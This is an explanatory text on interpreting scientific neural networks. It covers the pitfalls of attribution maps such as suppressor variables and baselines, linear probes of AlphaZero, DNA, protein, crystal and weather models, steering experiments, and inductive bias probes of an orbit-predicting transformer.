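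An attribution score may not show how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Suppose two networks predict a gene's activity from the concentration x of one protein, with a baseline of 0 and an actual concentration of 1. Network A predicts an activity of x. Network B's prediction rises twice as fast, peaks at 1.5 when x is 0.75, then falls at the same rate to 1 when x is 1. Both predictions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual concentration, so any complete method must give the protein a credit of 1 in both networks. But slightly more protein would raise the predicted activity in A and lower it in B.

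Completeness requires attributions to sum to the change in a model's output between two endpoints, but a flexible model can produce the same change while behaving differently in between. Linearity extends this problem to models with many inputs. If a model is a sum of pieces that each depend on one input, integrated gradients and Shapley values calculate each input's attribution from its own piece alone, and can miss a peak like B's in any of them.

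The theorem concerns what can happen across a class of models. It means that a researcher can't rely on the method's mathematics to guarantee that the credits for a particular trained network are informative, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then answering it by running the model repeatedly. In the example, setting x to 1.1 answers the question, since A predicts 1.1 and B predicts 0.8. In-silico mutagenesis and inserting motifs into random DNA at different distances are both direct queries of this kind. Direct queries take a lot of computation when a question involves many inputs at once, so a map is still useful for choosing which queries to run.

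### Credit for an input that carries no information

Suppose a researcher records brain activity through two channels to tell whether a person is performing a certain task. The first channel picks up the signal of interest, s, plus a distractor, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain researchers against reading a model's weights as a map of the brain.

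When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the predictor outputs 1. Gradient times input assigns a credit of 3 to the first channel and −2 to the second. Integrated gradients gives the same answer from the baseline (0,0) because the predictor is linear. The second channel's credit is two thirds the size of the first's, although x₂ on its own carries no information about s. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction only by helping the model remove noise from another input.

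The credits correctly describe the predictor, since its output would jump from 1 to 3 if the second electrode failed and read 0. They would be wrong as a finding about the brain, and a surgeon who used them to locate the brain area involved in the task could cut in the wrong place. They also do not show that the prediction varies with the heartbeat. A stronger heartbeat raises both channels equally, and the predictor uses x₂ to cancel it, so the output stays the same.

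A suppressor can even get more weight than the informative input. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that credit suppressors, including the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, and Shapley values under common definitions. In its medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. A map would then credit age, and a reader might mistake age for a risk factor.

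*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders. A confounder is associated with the target but a suppressor isn't, so removing a confounder may make a model more reliable in a new hospital, while removing a suppressor may only make it worse.

The result also depends on how a method handles missing inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of Shapley values and argues that neither is right for every purpose. One fills in a missing input without regard to the others and is "true to the model". The other estimates it from the inputs that are present and is "true to the data". If s and d are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal spread, the first version gives credits of 3 and −2, as before. The second gives 1.25 and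 −0.25, so the suppressor's credit shrinks but doesn't disappear.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to measure how each input varies with the model's output. In the two-channel example the output equals s, so x₁ gets a positive score and x₂ gets zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended this to neural networks with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, then measures how each input feature varies with that linear model's output among nearby training examples.

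One test of PatternLocal used a target that depends on two signals together, the sign of s₁ × s₂, with the inputs x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient all gave substantial credit to the suppressor x₃, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal needs enough training data near the input being explained. It also corrects only for suppressors, so an input it credits may be associated with the target without being a cause.

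### Tests with a known answer

Real data seldom come with a correct attribution map, so researchers build artificial data that do. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis and colleagues (2021) designed a benchmark in which the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, so every feature's true contribution is known. They trained a network on this data and compared several methods' maps with the truth. They concluded that the gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) may be suitable for measuring sensitivity, but that sensitivity is different from attribution. For instance, if one location contributes x² to the output, then at x = −3 it adds 9 compared with a baseline of 0, but the gradient there is −6, so reading the gradient as a contribution would give the wrong sign as well as the wrong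 size.

A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), used images of circular and square frames to test convolutional networks. In the correct attribution map, which assumes a blank image as the baseline, pixels in circles count towards one class and pixels in squares towards the other. The paper also cautions that a trained network only approximates the intended function, so even a perfect map of the network would differ slightly from the correct one.

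Other benchmarks count an input feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used this definition and found that many popular methods performed poorly. The later XAI-TRIS benchmark, which Gjølbye and colleagues used, extends the idea to tasks that a linear model can't solve. It contains 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, with shapes made of four blocks, like Tetris pieces, hidden in background noise. In the simplest task, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other. In a harder task, the pieces move and rotate. When the noise is smooth rather than independent from pixel to pixel, background pixels become suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate the noise lying over a shape. PatternLocal consistently outperformed the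 other methods on this benchmark and produced fewer false positives.

These two kinds of benchmark would score integrated gradients differently on the two-channel example. The method recovers the contributions to x₁ − x₂ perfectly, so it would get full marks under Mamalakis and colleagues' rule. It would fail under the other rule because it assigns importance to x₂, which has no association with the target. A benchmark score is therefore informative only if the benchmark's definition of importance matches the researcher's question. Haufe and colleagues add that different quality measures rank the same methods inconsistently, which lets developers choose a measure that favours their own method.

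Two studies of weather models show how much the baseline matters. Koprolin and colleagues used a blurred copy of the day's weather, while *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) used the long-term average of each quantity. In a continent-wide heatwave, the high temperatures could get a lot of credit against the long-term average but would get little against the blurred copy, which contains the same heatwave. Both maps would be correct, but the one based on the long-term average would explain why the forecast differs from normal, while the one based on the blurred copy would explain how local detail affected it.

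Random sampling can make an attribution method produce different maps for the same input. Koprolin and colleagues ran RISE twice on the same forecasts with different random masks. With 32 masks, the two maps had an average correlation of only 0.06. With 1,024 masks, the correlation rose to 0.68, but the maps still differed visibly.

DNA models have further sources of noise. Nagai and colleagues explain that a network can predict well on unseen sequences and still respond erratically to tiny changes, which makes gradient-based maps unstable. Gradients also cover changes that no real DNA can undergo, because they ignore the rule that the four numbers encoding a position must add up to 1. Suppose the slopes for A, C, G and T at one position are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If the letter present is C, gradient times input gives it a credit of 0.5, although no other letter would lower the prediction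 and an A would raise it. One correction subtracts the average slope, 0.6, from all four. The credit for C becomes −0.1, which correctly shows that C gives a slightly lower prediction than the average letter there.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Attribution maps sometimes help researchers discover that a network relies on something it shouldn't. Haufe and colleagues cite a study in which such maps helped identify a watermark in the training images as a confounder. A watermark is an easy case because it sits in one place and any viewer knows it isn't part of the subject. A hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray would be easy to spot for the same reasons.

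The evidence is much weaker for shortcuts that nobody has thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in images and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They tested whether explanations would reveal this to a user who didn't know what to look for. Feature attribution and two other types of explanation were ineffective, especially for artefacts that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also made some models appear to depend on an artefact when they didn't.

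*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective after all, and proposes scoring any type of explanation on whether it can reveal an unknown shortcut. The score compares explanations of models that rely on a shortcut with explanations of models that don't. This is a fair way to test an explanation method, but someone with a single model trained on flawed data has no clean model for comparison.

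Many confounders in biology resemble the blurred background more than the watermark. If a laboratory's chemistry favours DNA rich in G and C, the resulting attribution could be spread thinly over hundreds of letters, with no motif for a reader to notice. McAnany and colleagues were able to remove the bias of the enzyme MNase because they already knew about it.

Maps may be more useful when a prediction is visibly wrong. Lucatelli and colleagues examined a weather model's forecast for 27 August 2020, six hours after Hurricane Laura made landfall in the United States. The model predicted the air temperature at one location accurately, and the map gave most of the credit to the temperature near that spot six hours earlier. For rainfall, which the model predicted poorly, the map spread the credit over many inputs. Temperature and pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere received the most, while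 moisture and wind received little or none. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the model, which works on a coarse grid, had learned to associate rain with large-scale weather patterns instead of using the processes that produce it.

### Checking a map before using it

The quickest check for integrated gradients is completeness, which means that the credits add up to the total change in the prediction. If they don't, the calculation used too few points along the path. With only four points, Lucatelli and colleagues recovered a median of 96% of the change for 50 of the model's worst predictions, but some cases fell well short, so they recommend eight points where computing power allows. Koprolin and colleagues used 64 points and came within about 1% of the total change in most cases, and within 3% in the worst case. Even when the gap is small, the baseline may be a poor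 choice.

The next check is to randomise the model's weights and see how much the maps change, preferably with a comparison that shows what counts as a large change. Lucatelli and colleagues made maps for the trained model and for five random versions of it. The trained model's maps resembled the random models' maps less than those resembled each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that a method can pass this test and still be uninformative for the task at hand. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a later variant of the test that makes the results more stable by averaging them over slightly noisy copies of the input.

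Deletion tests check whether highly credited inputs affect the prediction. Lucatelli and colleagues replaced inputs with their average values, starting with the most highly credited, and recorded how far the forecast moved. They compared this with deleting inputs in random order and with deleting the largest values first. Integrated gradients identified the weather variables that moved the forecast most, and was better at this than ranking inputs by size. The team never deleted the target's own previous value, because the model copies it directly to the output, so any method that ranked it first would have looked good.

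A careful user also repeats the analysis with a second reasonable baseline, another method and a retrained network. If a motif disappears in one of these maps, the user needs to find out why before reporting the motif. The user can test how well the method works on that kind of data by planting a known pattern in the training data and checking whether the map recovers it, though the real pattern may be harder to find.

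None of these checks detects a suppressor. Deleting x₂ from the two-channel example makes the predictions worse, so a deletion test would confirm that x₂ matters. The user has to check in the data whether the credited input is associated with the measured outcome. Even a lack of association can be ambiguous. In Gjølbye and colleagues' example with two signals, x₁ alone also has no association with the target, because it is informative only in combination with the other inputs.

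## Reading known concepts from a network's layers with probes

Attribution maps can't show whether BPNet detects a Sox2 site once and reuses the result, because they leave out the layers between input and output. Researchers can examine those layers with probes.

### How to fit a probe

Researchers need one layer's activation, h, and the property's true value for each input. The values may come from a database, a measurement or a formula. The network's own weights stay fixed, and a linear probe predicts the value as a weighted sum:

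g(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the offset b that make the squared error small. For a yes-or-no property, the probe turns the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The researchers then score the probe on inputs they did not use for fitting. For numerical properties, the usual score is R², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared differences from the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Researchers can repeat the procedure for each layer to find where in the network the property becomes readable. They can also repeat it on copies of the network saved during training to find when the property becomes readable.

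A high score means that a weighted sum can extract the property from the layer. The information was already in the input, because a layer can only rearrange what it receives or lose some of it. A low score is harder to interpret, since the layer may encode the property in a form the probe can't read.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without learning from human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes to test whether it had still formed human concepts. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves, and the paper studies only the network. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result of the game. Its main part has 20 layers, each with an activation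 of 16,384 numbers.

Labels are readily available for chess because programmers have written many human concepts into conventional chess engines as formulas. The team took one set of concepts from the engine Stockfish 8, including material (the value of the pieces), imbalance (how well each side's mix of pieces works together), mobility, king safety, threats, space, passed pawns and the total score of a position. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as forks, pins, contested files and details of pawn structure.

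For most concepts they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They also penalised large weights so that each probe would rely on only a small part of the activation. The longer preprint, which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) posted under the same title, describes how the results varied:

| Concept | When and where a linear probe could read it |
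|---|---|
| Value of one side's pieces, by simple count | Always, even from the raw input |
| Stockfish's total score | Rose after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at 128,000; R² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Being in check; being able to capture the opponent's queen | Rose over the first few layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rose through all the layers |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance | Peaked in an early layer of the trained network, then dropped |
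| Some pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on the bishop's colour | Poorly even at best; a few stayed near zero |

Probes could barely read many concepts until about training step 32,000 of a million. After that, probe accuracy typically rose with depth until around layer 10. A second training run gave very similar results.

Three baselines support the conclusion that training made these concepts more accessible. Probes did poorly on the raw input for many concepts, poorly on the untrained network, and no better than chance on random labels. The drop for threats and imbalance suggests that the network uses this information early and then discards it, or that later layers encode it in a form a linear probe can't read. The poor results for pawns may partly reflect the penalty on weights, because there are more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs more of the activation to track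 them.

In 12 of the probe's worst predictions of Stockfish's total score, it rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for a capture in progress because its search program will play it out. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little because AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange.

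They also fitted a formula that predicts the network's evaluation of a position from the human concepts. Material received weight early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats gained most of their weight from 32,000 steps onwards. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, compared games between saved versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He judged that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it valued material better, and that the version at 64,000 won mainly through better king safety. This agreement is good evidence about the order in which AlphaZero's play developed. But the formula shows only that the network's evaluation varies with king safety, and another concept that usually accompanies king safety could produce the same result.

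### When the probe does the work

A more powerful probe may compute the property rather than read it from the network. In the gene with two binding sites, x₁ and x₂ are 1 for an intact site and 0 for a destroyed one. The property "exactly one site is intact" is true for (1,0) and (0,1) but false for (0,0) and (1,1). No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can separate these cases, but a probe with one hidden layer can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is 1 when the property is true and 0 when it is false. This probe would score 100% on the raw input, without any processing by the scientific model.

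Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn on its own. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

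Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes such as helices. In an invented example, a researcher probes a protein model for whether each amino acid lies in a helix. For the control task, the researcher randomly labels each of the 8,000 possible fragments of three amino acids "helix" or "not helix". A linear probe scores 84% on the real task and 58% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A larger probe scores 86% and 81%, a selectivity of 5 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have reached that accuracy by memorising which fragments usually form helices.

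Hewitt and Liang's actual results followed this pattern. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8% on the same two tasks. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% and left the part-of-speech score almost unchanged. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective, perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read in the first.

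A weakness of control tasks is that a high score may reflect how clearly the layer encodes word identity as well as how much the probe can memorise, because the random labels depend on word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this criticism after its own method scored 74% on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective method, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

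Description-length probing instead measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov score a probe by how compactly it can encode the labels. In the online version, the probe predicts each label from the activation after training only on earlier examples. Each label adds −log₂ p bits to the total code length, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. A correct answer given 50% probability adds 1 bit, and one given 90% adds about 0.15 bits. If two probes both end up 95% accurate, the one that gets there after 100 examples will have a much shorter total code length than the one that needs 10,000.

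The choice of probe can reverse a comparison between networks. *ProtSent* (2026) retrained protein models so that related proteins would have similar activations. The retrained models did better overall than the originals when the probe copied the labels of the three nearest proteins, but worse with a linear probe.

### Comparing a probe with simpler explanations

Even a linear probe needs an untrained network as a control. A wide layer with random weights computes many combinations of its inputs, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated data generated by two hidden variables, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network only about 100 neurons wide.

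They then reversed the prediction and measured how much of the variation in the activations the two variables could explain. Among networks with 1,024 neurons, the variables explained about 20% of the variation in a random network, 78% in one trained without a penalty on large weights, and 99% in one trained with a strong penalty. The ordinary probe score was perfect for both trained networks, so a high probe score doesn't show that a concept dominates a layer.

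For scientific models, a second control is to predict the property from something simple in the input. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, probed two models, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces and stresses in it. They used 154,875 crystals and compared each probe with one that knew only the crystal's chemical composition. These are some of the R² scores:

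| Property | Composition only | ORB-v3 | UMA-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy above hull (how unstable the crystal is) | 0.296 | 0.948 | 0.960 |
| Band gap (which separates metals from insulators) | 0.698 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.882 | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| Magnetic-moment density | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

As the first column shows, most of the 0.84 for magnetism comes from knowing which elements are present. The gain for band gap is more interesting because neither model trained on band gaps. Networks with random weights did much worse on band gap and energy above hull, so training contributed a lot there. The probes were boosted decision trees, which can compute more than a linear probe, so they may have done some of the computation themselves. A high R² also doesn't guarantee a useful prediction. Typical errors for energy above hull were 0.090 to 0.103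 electronvolts per atom, too large to decide whether a borderline crystal is stable enough to exist.

The equivalent control for DNA is to count short strings of letters. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) tested five foundation models on 57 classification tasks, such as recognising promoters and splice sites. A classifier given only the frequency of each six-letter string outperformed probes on the activations of Evo2-1B on 52 tasks, DNABERT-2 on 44, HyenaDNA on 40, Caduceus-Ph on 26 and NTv3-650M on 13. Adding NTv3's activations to the string frequencies improved results on 46 of the 57 tasks.

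Civale and colleagues then shuffled the DNA while keeping the count of every six-letter sequence the same. Accuracy fell much more for NTv3 than for DNABERT-2, even after retraining the probes, so NTv3's activations contain useful information about the order of the letters. The other models may have learned more than their poor results suggest, because the comparison used only activations from their final layers, averaged over each sequence in the main tests. A concept can be easier to read in an earlier layer, as threats are in AlphaZero.

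A study of the weather model Aurora shows why a raw-input baseline matters. *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2025) found that a linear probe on the output of Aurora's first stage could distinguish land from sea with 99.89% accuracy. But a map of land and sea is one of Aurora's inputs, so the probe may have recovered a number that the model passed along. For the most extreme heat, the probe was 98.99% accurate but missed about a fifth of the cases. Judging from the published scores, a classifier that never predicted extreme heat would have been right about 97% of the time. The data covered only two and a half days in July 2024.

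Probes can also show how a prediction develops across a network's layers. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich (2026) fitted a linear transformation with an offset from each middle layer's activations to the input format of the model's last stage, so that this stage could turn them into weather maps. In GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, the forecasts developed from coarse patterns to fine detail.

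*Match and Correct* (Khire, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) similarly probed OpenFold, an open version of the protein-structure model AlphaFold2. At each of 48 layers, the probes estimated the distance between every two amino acids in OpenFold's final predicted structure. With one linear probe for all proteins, R² rose from 0.50 to 0.83 by layer 18, stayed nearly flat until layer 33 and then climbed to 0.93. Yet in the middle layers, skipping one component that helps process evolutionary information from related proteins badly damaged the final structure. Layers can therefore matter even where the probe curve is flat, since they may be computing something other than the probed property.

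### Related sequences in the test set

Many proteins and genes descend from common ancestors, so randomly splitting biological data often puts close relatives in both the training and test sets. A probe can then succeed by recognising the family, without detecting the property being tested for. In an example from *Refnd* (2026), many peptides (short proteins) in a random test set shared well over half their sequence with a training peptide, and some were almost identical to one.

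The usual remedy, which *GRIMM* (2026) applies to enzymes, is to group similar sequences and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. This reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. *Refnd* found that a split made with the popular clustering program MMseqs2 still left a substantial share of test peptides too similar to the training set. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) takes another precaution, comparing positive and negative examples from the same proteins so that recognising the protein doesn't help.

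Splitting the probe's data carefully doesn't control what the foundation model was trained on. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), a review, warns that models such as ESM-2 were trained on huge protein collections that may include relatives of the test sequences. Crystals have near-duplicates too, but when Stepurko and Laulainen kept related compounds together in the split, their scores fell by at most 0.04.

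### From readable to used

None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers need a causal intervention, such as erasing the concept. If d is the concept's direction, with length one, then

h′ = h − (h·d)d

removes the part of the activation that lies along d. For h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the reading h·d is 2, and subtracting 2d leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero. If the output changes much more than it does after erasing random directions, the network probably used something stored along d.

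Finding no change is weaker evidence, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) took the activations of several molecular models and removed everything that a linear map could predict from chemical composition. Boosted trees could still recover the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained, with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95. The paper treats this as a reason to distrust powerful probes. But the later layers of a network are also nonlinear, and might recover the erased information in the same way.

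Erasing a direction can also remove information about other concepts. If binding sites tend to be rich in G and C, a probe's direction for "binding site" will probably contain some information about G and C content, so erasing it will remove some of that information too.

Steering instead shifts the activation along the direction, h′ = h + αd, where α sets the size of the shift. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) steered the protein-structure models ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. They found a direction for electric charge by subtracting the average activation of negatively charged amino acids from that of positively charged ones. In proteins with two neighbouring helices, they steered one helix towards positive charge and the other towards negative, leaving the amino acid sequence unchanged. In some cases the predicted helices turned into a hairpin, two strands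 lying side by side, as one might expect if opposite charges attract. Steering both strands of existing hairpins towards the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) further apart. Random directions of matching size had weaker effects.

The same experiment shows that a network may not use information at every layer where a probe can read it. Probes could read charge from the sequence activations at every depth, but steering it changed the structure mainly when done in the early layers. By the later layers, the models had copied the information into a separate set of activations for pairs of amino acids. Distances between amino acids became readable in these pair activations, with an R² of about 0.9, and steering the distances also produced hairpins.

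Steering can create activations that no real input would produce. Lu and colleagues pushed the distance direction by 20 times its normal spread, and some of their interventions gave structures with broken chains or overlapping atoms. In a related experiment, they copied activations from one protein into another. Excluding the bad structures lowered that experiment's success rate, but the effects still appeared at the same depths in the network. McGrath and colleagues gave the risk of unrealistic activations as one reason intervening on chess concepts is difficult. Another is that the concepts depend on each other. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

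Lu and colleagues showed that charge influences the predicted fold, but they did not make the proteins and test them. Researchers have developed separate tests, called inductive bias probes, for whether a network has learned the law behind its data.

### Only what the researcher can label

A probe can only find concepts that researchers have labelled. In AlphaZero, the probe scores for most human concepts stopped rising halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts mainly covered the earlier layers, and that the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something the team had not labelled. They also split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, but most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev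 and colleagues later searched the network for chess concepts that people did not already have.

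## Testing whether an accurate predictor has learned the underlying law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This rule predicts a planet's position almost perfectly, but it doesn't explain the shape and applies only to orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by proposing that two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this law also explains the tides and the path of a thrown stone.

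A neural network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Newton's law, something like Kepler's ellipses, or neither. An ordinary probe can't always show which, because researchers can often decode several different descriptions of a system from the same activations.

### Extrapolating from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed studying how a trained network learns something new. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some of them when it extrapolates. These preferences are its inductive bias. A physicist with a few measurements of a planet will extrapolate using masses, distances and velocities, and a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should do the same.

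Their procedure is called an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read anything from the activations. The researchers first postulate a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then generate many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state, and fine-tune (further train) a separate copy of the network on each one. Finally, they compare each copy's answers for inputs outside its dataset with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

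An unseen input often has no single correct answer, because several functions of the state may fit the same small dataset. The comparison is therefore about which inputs receive similar answers across all the copies. If there are finitely many states and each answer m(x) is 0 or 1, two measures are enough:

- R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′).
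- D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is the probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. A researcher makes four datasets, one for each way of assigning 0 or 1 to these two positions, and fine-tunes a copy of the network on each. The copies give these answers for the three sequences, which were not in their datasets:

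| Correct answers for positions 2 and 3 | R | RRL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network gives the same answer for R and RRL in three of the four rows, so R-IB is 0.75. Its answers for R and RR differ in two rows, and its answers for RRL and RR differ in one, so D-IB is 3 out of 8, or 0.375. The oracle would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, because two positions with random labels differ half the time. The network's one error is in the third row, where it gives RRL the answer for RR, perhaps because both sequences begin with the same two moves. Both measures are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

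For orbits, where states and answers are continuous, the test uses the average squared difference between the answers for two inputs. If the oracle's answers for two orbits are close across the datasets, the network's answers should be close too.

### The orbital transformer

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the planets' small pull on each other. The network learned to predict the next position of each planet from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousand times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets would stand still.

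The inductive bias probe fine-tuned the networks on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, where the correct answer was a weighted sum of the numbers in the Newtonian state. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with very similar states.

The team then tested force directly. They fine-tuned the network on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states did well. They also fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. One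 was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance or the second mass, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The search recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the same fine-tuned network produced all five samples. A more cautious reading is that no short formula described its predictions, so the search returned whichever formula fit each sample best.

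The training task also didn't require the network to track a planet's mass, which appears in the force law but has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. In another experiment, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. It still did poorly, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

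### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in two simpler domains. One was a counter like the one in the example, but with up to five positions, and the other was the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The networks saw only sequences of moves and learned to predict the next one. With five positions on the line, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but its R-IB was 0.48 and its D-IB 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures.

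In Othello, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Its R-IB was 0.70, about the same as for a transformer fine-tuned from random weights, and its D-IB was lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.84. But when both networks were trained to predict which player had more tiles, the one that had already learned to predict Othello moves was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for the other. A low score on the inductive bias probe therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing about the state.

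The errors suggest that the networks may have learned which moves are legal instead of the full board. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the networks often put tiles in the wrong places but still got the set of legal next moves right. They were also worse at distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. This fits the training task, which rewards a network for identifying possible moves.

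### A second look at the orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbital transformer's design made Newton's law hard to learn. Its input format divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of 768 adjustable numbers. These lists started random, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other.

Liu and colleagues applied a linear probe to the lists in the original trained network and recovered position with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered positions, a circular orbit broke up into four blurry clumps. They argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't work out the distance r, let alone a force that depends on 1/r². This may be part of the explanation, but the network predicted so accurately that it probably recovered position more precisely in a form the probe missed. Liu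 and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored nonlinearly.

In small experiments with sine waves, more data improved the map and more bins made it worse. According to a formula fitted to the results, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map's quality the same.

Feeding the coordinates in as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attributed this to errors that build up when a network uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

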